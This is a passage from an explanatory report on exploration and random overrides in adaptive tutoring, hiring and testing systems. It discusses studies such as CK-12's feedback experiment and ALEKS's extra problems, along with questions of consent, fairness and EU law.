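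The dialogue then had to continue somehow. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the program continued from the best response, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picked one of the others at random. The tutor never learned to copy the random choice. Exploration affected only the situations it met next, such as a student who is still confused after an unhelpful explanation. With maths word problems, the results were:

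| Exploration rate | Training examples | Problems solved within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 773 | 88.55% |
| 0.1 | 798 | 87.21% |
| 0.2 | 904 | 88.55% |
| 0.5 | 1,048 | 90.24% |

The highest exploration rate raised accuracy by 1.68 percentage points over no exploration. With only 297 test problems, that is five more solved, while a rate of 0.1 led to four fewer. Both differences could be due to chance. In the same series of experiments, choosing a different saved version of the tutor changed accuracy by 3.4 points. The highest rate also produced 36% more training examples, so even a real gain might have come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

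Exploring with simulated students takes up no child's time, so a rate of 0.5 is acceptable there. But Ambati and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not demonstrate human learning.

### Finding out which help works

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest live test in tutoring, which examined what to show students after a wrong answer. The researchers worked with CK-12, an American non-profit that offers free online courses. When a student gets a question wrong, CK-12's tutor may offer a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, some definitions, the first letter of the answer or no help at all, and then it lets her try again.

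Experts had written several kinds of help for most questions but could not tell in advance which would work best. Between August 2022 and May 2023, the tutor picked among them at random, with an equal chance for each, in six science courses. It did this for more than 23.8 million wrong answers from about a million students. The team analysed the 10,210 questions with at least 100 results for each kind of help, which gave 43,355 options to compare.

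One biology question about membrane proteins shows how much the choice can matter:

| Help shown | Students | Correct on the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 872 | 31% |
| Hint on the prefix "mono-" | 986 | 69% |
| Hint on the word "integral" | 940 | 26% |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 940 | 77% |
| Definitions of two terms | 936 | 26% |

Experts had written all of this material, but two of the four kinds of help did worse than no help. Without random assignment, CK-12 might have kept showing those two for years.

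The team then built a policy that gives everyone the most effective option for each question. They judged the options mainly by a combination of the second attempt and the student's estimated ability at the end of the session. If the data were too thin for that, they used the second attempt alone. In a live test with over 166,000 practice sessions, they compared this policy with random help:

| Course | Second attempts correct, random help | Second attempts correct, learned policy | Sessions completed, random help | Sessions completed, learned policy |
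|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| Life science | 55.9% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Physical science | 55.2% | 62.6% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Earth science | 59.3% | 65.8% | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Chemistry | 54.7% | 59.2% | 58.1% | 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% | 56.8% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

A session counts as completed when the student reaches ten correct answers. The learned policy did better throughout, although the difference in completed physics sessions is within the margin of error. Estimated ability also rose in every course, clearly in four of the six. These are better signs of learning than a correct second attempt, which may only mean that the student has read the answer in the paragraph.

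Random help is a weak baseline, however. A school could instead show the lesson paragraph every time. In the recorded biology data, that rule led to 61.5% correct second attempts, compared with 67.3% for the learned policy. For completed sessions, the figures were 83.7% and 84.0%. A simple rule might therefore provide most of the benefit for the whole session, though identifying that rule required the random data.

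In an earlier experiment, published in 2022, Prihar and colleagues found a much smaller benefit: a learning algorithm did only slightly better than randomly chosen help on 2,923 questions. They attributed this to the small sample, which averaged 6.5 results for each kind of help. If the success rate is around 55%, an estimate from 6.5 results has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 results. In CK-12's biology course, the best and worst options for a question differed by an average of 23 points, so 6.5 results would often be too few to tell them apart.

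Sample size was probably not the only reason. Prihar and colleagues judged help by whether the student got the next question right. Schmucker and colleagues found that this measure had almost no correlation with success on the second attempt. Even with hundreds of results per option, they could detect differences in final ability for only 11% of questions, compared with 70.5% for second-attempt success. A tutor designed to improve lasting knowledge needs much more exploration than one designed to improve the next answer.

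The team also tested whether choosing help to suit the individual student worked better than giving everyone the option that was best overall. Personalisation significantly improved second attempts for only three of the 7,458 kinds of help, and ability for only one. Most of the gain came from replacing poor material, which helps all students. Personalisation may still be useful for deciding which exercises a student should skip, since students differ more in what they already know than in which hint suits them. Most of the questions also tested simple recall, and individual differences may matter more in harder material.

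### Interviewing unusual applicants

Exploration might also help employers, who learn how good an applicant is only if they interview her. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science in *Hiring as Exploration*. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés.

The team compared the recruiters with two algorithms. One picked applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added an exploration bonus for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in the training data.

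| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, so exploration does not explain that improvement. Exploration did widen the range of people selected. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, almost twice that share of the exploring algorithm's selections, and about a third of that share of the other algorithm's. The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five points lower than the other's, and exploration may have caused that difference over the 16 months studied.

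The team applied both algorithms to old applications and did not use either to choose whom to interview, so only the recruiters' 10% is an observed result. It estimated the other two figures by weighting the outcomes of applicants the recruiters had interviewed, using each applicant's estimated probability of being interviewed. This works only if the recruiters saw nothing important that the records lack. That assumption is reasonable here because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the software had recorded.

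A second check used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. Among borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview but a strict one would not, those the exploring algorithm rated highly were more likely to be hired. They were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

The old records also limited what the algorithm could learn. If it chose 50 theatre graduates but the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it got only five results. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a company interviews unusual applicants, but gives little idea of how much the company would gain by learning from them. The working-paper version, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), adds a simulation in which applicant quality changes over time, and the exploring algorithms learned more effectively in that simulation.

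### What the first users pay

A system's first users supply the data that later users benefit from. Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, checked whether those first users got a worse course. They built a short linear algebra course for Amazon employees, with twelve activities of about five minutes each. A reinforcement-learning program started with no student data and chose each learner's next activity or moved her on to the final test. The program earned points when learners improved on the test and lost 0.2 points for each activity it assigned.

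Of the 1,987 people who enrolled, 1,830 got this program, 91 did all twelve activities in a fixed order, and 66 chose their own path. The program's learners improved more than the fixed-order group and did fewer activities. They improved about as much as the people who chose for themselves, but a smaller share of them dropped out.

Bassen and colleagues then compared the program's learners in successive groups of a hundred. Completion rates and test improvement stayed steady across groups, but the average number of activities fell from about ten to about four. The earliest learners therefore spent about half an hour longer to learn the same amount, though they still did fewer activities than people on the fixed course.

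The team chose this deliberately because earlier versions of the program had served the first learners badly in simulations. They changed the scoring to give the program a point as soon as it assigned an activity, and to deduct that point and the penalty only at the end. The untrained program therefore preferred longer courses, so the first learners spent extra time instead of missing something they needed. A skipping tutor could do the same by starting with a very high threshold and lowering it as evidence accumulates.

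The comparison between early and late learners was not randomised. People who sign up for a course immediately may be keener than those who join months later, and their enthusiasm could have made up for a worse policy. Fewer of the later learners complained of too many activities, but more of them found the course too short.

How much exploration harms early users also depends on what it is compared with. During CK-12's random phase, students answered 55.1% of second attempts correctly on the biology questions in the analysis. Under the policy that the team later derived from those answers, they would have answered about 66.4% correctly. Over 3.27 million wrong answers, the later policy could have prevented roughly 370,000 failed second attempts. But nobody knew that policy at the time, and the available help raised success by an average of 6.1 percentage points compared with no help. The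 random phase therefore probably didn't leave early students worse off than no help would have, although they were worse off than later students.

### Consent

Bassen and colleagues told learners that they were in a learning experiment, while Kuaishou's users did not know which videos in their feed were random. Adults can stop watching, but children can't easily refuse schoolwork, and their parents may not know that a tutor assigns some of it at random. One could reasonably object to experimenting on children without permission.

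Defenders of exploration can reply that a tutor without exploration is experimenting too, because it withholds practice based on a prediction and then collects no evidence on whether the prediction was right. When E-gostky overrides a skip, the student gets an exercise from the standard course, which she would have done without the software.

This is a good defence of overriding skips, but not of skipping extra exercises at random, or of the help CK-12 chose at random, which was sometimes worse than no help.

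Medical researchers often defend a randomised trial on the grounds that experts do not know which treatment is better. CK-12 could say the same of its hints, since its experts did not know which one would work. An override is harder to defend that way, because the tutor has already predicted that the student doesn't need the exercise. The justification has to be that the prediction is uncertain, the exercise takes only a couple of minutes, and the results protect other students from false skips.

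Asking every family for permission would respect their wishes, but it could bring selection bias back. Suppose that 8% of the 700 skips by students whose families agree are false, as are 18% of the 300 skips by students whose families refuse. The true rate is 11%, but the school would measure 8%, however much data it collected. If the school included everyone by default and let families opt out, fewer would probably leave. With 5% of skips missing and a measured rate of 8%, the true rate would be between 7.6% and 12.6%, whatever happened in the missing cases.

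If the tutor labelled an exercise "random check" when it appeared, some students would take it less seriously, and their answers would no longer represent how students who skipped it would have answered. E-gostky's message about skipped exercises already changed how students worked. A school can avoid this problem by explaining at the start of the year what the random checks are for and how often they happen, without marking individual exercises.

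### Who gets explored

Whether exploration is a burden or an opportunity depends on what the system normally withholds:

| Setting | What exploration adds | Who may benefit directly | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | An exercise | A student with a hidden gap | A student who already knows the material |
| Video | An unproven video | Its creator | The viewer |
| Hiring | An interview | An overlooked applicant | An applicant who would have had that place |
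| Lending | A loan | A borrower who repays | The lender, and a borrower who defaults |
| Fraud screening | A released payment | An honest customer | The victim of a fraudulent payment |
| Policing | A patrol in a less-watched area | Residents who want more protection | Residents who face needless stops |

Students who do exercises that a tutoring system would otherwise skip get some of the benefit, because each also gains from other students' answers. Suppose the system would skip 200 two-minute exercises for one student in a year. At an exploration rate of 10%, the student does 20 of them, which takes 40 minutes, and still saves six hours. If one skip in ten is a mistake, about two of those 20 exercises are practice the student needed. In fraud screening, the person who loses money never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the improved model, so an exploration rate that is fair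 in a classroom can be unfair in a payment system.

Random selection spreads the burden of exploration over time, but only among people from whom the policy withholds something. A tutor that skips exercises withholds ordinary ones mostly from strong students, so they do most of the extra work. That seems acceptable, since they also save the most time. With bonus exercises, the extra work falls on weaker students, who may find it discouraging as well as slow. A school could reasonably use a lower exploration rate for those exercises.

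Exploration is harder with small groups. Suppose a school wants 100 explored answers from each of two language groups. If the tutor makes 2,000 skips for the larger group and 200 for the smaller, it has to override 5% of the larger group's skips and 50% of the smaller group's. Children in the smaller group would lose half the time the tutor was supposed to save them. If the school uses 5% for both, it gets only ten answers from the smaller group and could easily miss a serious problem affecting those children.

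Neither choice is clearly fair. Equal rates spread the burden evenly but leave the smaller group with worse evidence about its own errors. Combining answers from several schools or years would give better evidence at the same rate, if the tutor and the students had not changed much. If that is impossible, a somewhat higher rate for the smaller group is easier to justify when its members benefit from the results.

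In hiring, applicants usually welcome the extra interviews that exploration gives them. But the number of interviews in the study by Li and colleagues was fixed, so each extra interview for an unusual applicant took one from somebody else. The exploration bonus also shrinks as the algorithm learns about a group. Li and colleagues point out that any increase in diversity from the bonus alone will then fade, unless the interviews show that the group's applicants are as good as the others. Exploration gives applicants a chance to correct a mistaken prediction but doesn't guarantee them a share of interviews.

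### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions, even when the results are used only to steer a student's learning. A tutoring system that estimates what a student knows and skips exercises accordingly appears to qualify. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people. Predicting a student's performance from past answers probably counts as profiling.

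It is less clear whether a tutor like E-gostky "continues to learn" in the legal sense. Its weekly updates changed the statistics on each exercise but not the forests, so a developer might argue that the article doesn't apply. But the article addresses outputs that affect later inputs, and the weekly averages are a plain example. If the developer refitted the forests on the tutor's own records, the argument would be hard to defend.

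The article does not require exploration. A developer could also keep a control group on the full course, or use difficulty estimates that account for students' ability. Exploration with recorded propensities has the advantage of producing evidence that the measures work, including a current estimate of false skips.

Recruitment and credit scoring are also on the high-risk list. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit-scoring entry, and ordinary video recommendation is not on the list. The duty will therefore fall on fields where exploration can do people more harm, while much of the evidence from live systems comes from video platforms, which the duty doesn't cover. These rules were due to apply to education from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed this to 2 December 2027.

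## Mandatory items and other content served regardless of the policy

A school can also get answers from students of every level by giving some exercises to everyone. E-gostky's content provider can mark an exercise as mandatory, which stops the engine from skipping it. Designers of adaptive exams face a similar problem, and several of their solutions can be used in a tutor.

### What mandatory exercises show

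If the exercise on halves is mandatory, all sixty strong students in the class of 100 do it, and on average six of the ten with a hidden misunderstanding fail at the first attempt. With a 10% override, only one of the ten would get the exercise on average. Making the exercise mandatory therefore helps the teacher find many more of the individual students who need help, but at two minutes each it takes 120 minutes of the strong students' time instead of 12.

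Teachers can also use a mandatory exercise to check a skill that students skipped earlier. If a student skipped every exercise on equivalent fractions and then fails a mandatory one that requires that skill, some of those skips were probably mistaken. A correct answer is weaker evidence that she has the skill if she could have solved the exercise without it.

A mandatory exercise's own average needs no weighting, but averages that combine it with optional exercises are still biased. E-gostky's forests use the average success rate for each learning unit, and a unit has about six exercises. Suppose one of the six is mandatory and the whole class would succeed 77% of the time on each, but strong students skip the five optional ones, so those show 50%. The unit's average is then about 55% instead of 77%.

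### What they leave out

Results on mandatory exercises are not direct evidence about optional ones. Teachers choose mandatory exercises for reasons such as importance or ease of grading, so these exercises may be harder than the rest or get more class time. If students fail 8% of the mandatory exercises that the policy would have skipped, the false-skip rate on optional exercises could be 3% or 15%. A school could choose its mandatory exercises at random each term, but it might then leave out ones that teachers need for grading.

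Students also work differently when they are graded. They may revise beforehand, try harder than usual or get help, so their results may not show how they would have done on ordinary practice.

Comparing the scores of students who practised with those of students who skipped is misleading, even on an exercise that everyone does. Students in both of E-gostky's groups took its quizzes, for example. In the adaptive group, students who did more exercises scored slightly lower (correlations of −0.21 and −0.07), while in the baseline group they scored higher (0.22 and 0.33). Vainas and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the engine skipped more for students who had mastered the material. They also argue from it that some practice doesn't improve mastery, but the correlations can't show that, because the engine gave more practice to weaker students, who would have scored lower anyway.

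Mandatory exercises also miss students who have left or fallen behind. In E-gostky's trial, 204 students took the first quiz and 174 took the second, but only 169 have scores for both. One school lost no students between the quizzes, while another lost 18 of 69. If 15 of 100 students leave before a mandatory exercise and 80% of the others succeed, the success rate for the original class could be anywhere from 68% to 83%.

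### Sending students back

E-gostky also sends a student back to a skipped exercise if she fails the one after it. Suppose that the next exercise depends on the same idea as the exercise on halves, so that each strong student has the same chance of success on both: 0.95 for the fifty who understand it and 0.40 for the other ten. The table compares the answers that each override would collect from the sixty strong students:

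| Override | Strong students who do the exercise | Misjudged students among them | Expected success rate | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration at 10% | 6 | 1 | 86% | Students who have left, and a random 90% of the rest |
| Mandatory item | 60 | 10 | 86% | Students who have left |
| Sending back after a failure | 8.5 | 6 | 56% | Students who have left, and everyone who passed the next exercise |

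An analyst who treated the returning students as typical would estimate that 44% of the skips were false, when the true rate is 14%. Weighting can't correct this, because students who pass the next exercise have no chance of being sent back, which violates the support condition. The tutor should still send students back, because about 70% of those who return have the misunderstanding. But it should mark their answers in the log and leave them out of the exercise's average.

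### Trial questions in adaptive exams

Designers of an adaptive exam must know how hard a question is before the software can use it. The NCLEX, the licensing exam for American nurses, has been adaptive since 1994, and its software picks questions that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. According to NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), the exam's developers first give each new question to a large sample of candidates as a "pretest item". Answers to pretest items don't affect a candidate's ability estimate or whether she passes. If the question meets the statistical standards, it can count in later exams.

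According to the test-preparation company ATI (2026), each exam includes 15 of these unscored questions. An exam has between 85 and 150 questions, so roughly 10% to 18% of the questions a candidate answers are there to improve the test for other people. A tutor could similarly give new exercises to everyone until it has enough answers to decide who can skip them. However, this trial period only establishes an exercise's difficulty at the start. Its average can drift like any other exercise's once the policy begins choosing who sees it.

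PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, continues to explore throughout the test. *Introduction of multistage adaptive testing design in PISA 2018* (Yamamoto, Shin and Khorramdel, 2019) describes its three-stage adaptive reading test. After each of the first two stages, the software puts the student in a low, medium or high group based on her answers so far. A student in the low group has a 90% chance of getting an easier set of questions next and a 10% chance of getting a harder one. The odds are reversed for the high group and even for the medium group. Weaker students therefore sometimes get questions that the software would not normally give them, as they do when E-gostky's override serves a skipped bonus exercise.

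In a simulation with 75,600 students, the estimated difficulties were nearly as accurate as when students received questions at random. The standard deviation of the errors was 0.027, compared with 0.023. The adaptive test also measured students' ability about 4.5% more precisely on average. Yamamoto and colleagues did not compare the adaptive test with a version that always followed the rule, so the simulation doesn't show how much the 10% contributed.

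### Anchor items

PISA's designers also put some of the same questions into several versions of the test. These shared questions, called *anchor items*, make it possible to compare groups that otherwise answered different questions. Mandatory exercises can serve the same purpose in a tutor.

Suppose that 50% of weak students and 95% of strong students succeed on a mandatory exercise. Only weak students do exercise X, and 30% succeed. Only strong students do exercise Y, and 80% succeed. Y appears easier, but the students who did it were stronger. Under the simple item response formula, difficulty is ability minus the log-odds of success:

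$$b = \theta - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the weak students' ability is set to 0, the strong students' ability, estimated from the mandatory exercise, is 2.94. The difficulty of X is then 0.85 and that of Y is 1.56, so Y is harder.

An error in the anchor affects everything that depends on it. If weak students copy answers on the mandatory exercise and 80% succeed instead of 50%, the strong students appear to be only 1.56 above them. Y's estimated difficulty drops to 0.17, so Y wrongly appears easier than X. Using several anchors reduces this risk, as does checking whether each one still works as it used to. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes comparing results on repeated questions with those from earlier years, and looking for questions that work differently between countries.

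### The extra problem in ALEKS

Every ALEKS assessment includes a random question like the ones that Matayoshi and colleagues used to measure forgetting. The initial assessment in a course has at most 30 questions, and the software chooses up to 29 of them adaptively, favouring topics that the student seems to have about a 50% chance of knowing. The remaining question, called the *extra problem*, covers a topic drawn with equal probability from the whole course. Students can't distinguish it from the other questions, and their answers to it don't affect their results (Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, 2021, *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory*).

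The adaptive questions produce few answers on topics that the software is already confident about. The extra problem covers those topics too, so the developers can check how often students succeed on topics that ALEKS has judged they know. Cosyn and colleagues report the results from 3.1 million initial assessments:

| Course | Correct on topics judged known | Correct on uncertain topics | Correct on topics judged unknown |
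|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-grade maths | 79% | 43% | 11% |
| College algebra | 74% | 43% | 11% |
| College placement | 84% | 45% | 10% |

Students don't have to learn topics that ALEKS classifies as already known, so wrong answers in the first column are similar to false skips. The rate of wrong answers ranges from 16% to 26%. Some are careless mistakes, which are much more common than lucky guesses because most questions require the student to work out and enter an answer. If students slip on 10% of the questions they can do, and never guess correctly, the sixth-graders knew about 88% of the topics in that column. Mistakes are also more common on the most advanced topics that ALEKS credits a student with. In the placement test, students answered only about 70% of questions on those topics correctly.

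The developers also used the extra problem to find out how long the placement test needs to be. They compared students' answers to it with the software's predictions after each question and found that the predictions barely improved after the tenth. They later used the extra problem to compare a new version of the assessment with the old one.

One extra question per assessment takes little time, but it provides little data on each topic unless there are many students. The placement test has a fixed list of 314 topics and produced nearly 9,000 answers for each. Teachers can customise the other courses, where many topics rarely or never appear as the extra problem. A class of thirty sixth-graders who each take five assessments would produce 150 answers, spread over about 385 topics. Those answers are enough to estimate a rough overall error rate, but not to judge individual exercises.

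Choosing questions at random also can't make students answer them honestly. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used extra problems from the ALEKS placement test to study the effects of AI chatbots. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones.

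For a student with a 60% chance of success, these changes would lower that chance to about 53% or raise it to about 74%. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%, and the records don't show who used a chatbot. Still, the results most likely went in opposite directions because some unsupervised students used AI to answer. A mandatory exercise that students do at home for a grade has the same weakness, even though everyone does it.

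### A group without adaptation

A school can also keep some students off the adaptive engine. In PISA's 2022 maths test, the OECD randomly gave 25% of students a version that did not adapt to their answers, so that every question would get answers from students of all levels. This does those students little harm, because PISA measures countries and regions and has no consequences for individuals. But students kept off an adaptive tutor lose the time it would have saved them.

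In return, the school gets answers to every exercise from a random sample of students. If the engine also records which exercises it would have skipped for them, the school can check those decisions against the students' results, as the E-gostky team did before launch.

Having a comparison group of 10% of students do the whole course adds about as much total time as a 10% override, since in both cases students do a tenth of the exercises that the policy would skip. The override spreads this extra time over all students instead of concentrating it in one group. But each student still misses 90% of the exercises the policy would skip, so the override can't show what happens to a student who does the whole course. With a comparison group, the school can measure the engine's overall effect on time and learning.

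The data are free of bias from the policy's selection but may have other biases. E-gostky's baseline students could not earn skips and guessed more often, so their failures may overstate the rate of false skips among students who use the engine. The groups may also stop being comparable if students without the engine get bored and leave. Between the trial's two quizzes, the number of quiz-takers fell by 13% in the adaptive group and 18% in the baseline group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

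It would be unfair to keep the same students in the group for years, so the school could make the group permanent but draw new members each term. Students who have used the engine before may still work differently because of it, which makes the comparison most reliable among students new to the tutor.

### A design for a small tutor

Suppose a tutor has 400 students, and a term's course has ten units with 21 two-minute exercises each. The policy would skip a quarter of the exercises for each student. A reasonable design would have three parts:

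- The last exercise in each unit is a mandatory check. Students do it in class, and it doesn't count toward their grades.
- A random 40 students form the comparison group and do every exercise.
- For the other 360, the tutor overrides 5% of its skips and records the propensities.

| Part of the design | Question it answers | Answers per term |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory checks | Which students lack a skill that they skipped? | 4,000 |
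| Random override | What share of the current skips are false? | About 900 |
| Comparison group | Does the tutor save time without reducing learning? | 8,400, including about 2,000 on optional exercises the policy would have skipped |
| Checks and override together | Does practice on a skipped exercise help later? | The check results of students with and without overrides |

The override gives a better estimate of false skips than the comparison group, although it produces fewer than half as many relevant answers. If the true rate is 10% and the correlation between answers from the same student is 0.25, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with the override and 2.4 with the comparison group. The group's 2,000 answers come from only 40 students, so many of them are partly redundant.

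To measure learning, the school would compare the two groups' average scores on the mandatory checks. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points after one term. The school would probably detect only a large loss of learning in that time, but four terms with newly drawn groups would halve the standard error.

The last row of the table holds only if chance decided which students practised. Within each unit, the school can compare students who did an exercise because of an override with similar students who skipped it. If about 80% pass the checks, the standard error of this comparison is at least 1.4 points after one term. In ALEKS, extra practice on a topic improved later results by only about two points, so the school would need several terms of data to detect a similar effect.

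The tutor would also send students back after a failed exercise but exclude their answers from the averages. Students who stop using the tutor could do the checks on paper, since the software can't reach them.

Together, the three parts use just under a fifth of the time the tutor could otherwise save. If that is too much, the school could shrink the comparison group after a few terms, because the tutor's overall effect probably changes slowly. But it should keep the override running, since the false-skip rate may change with each new class.
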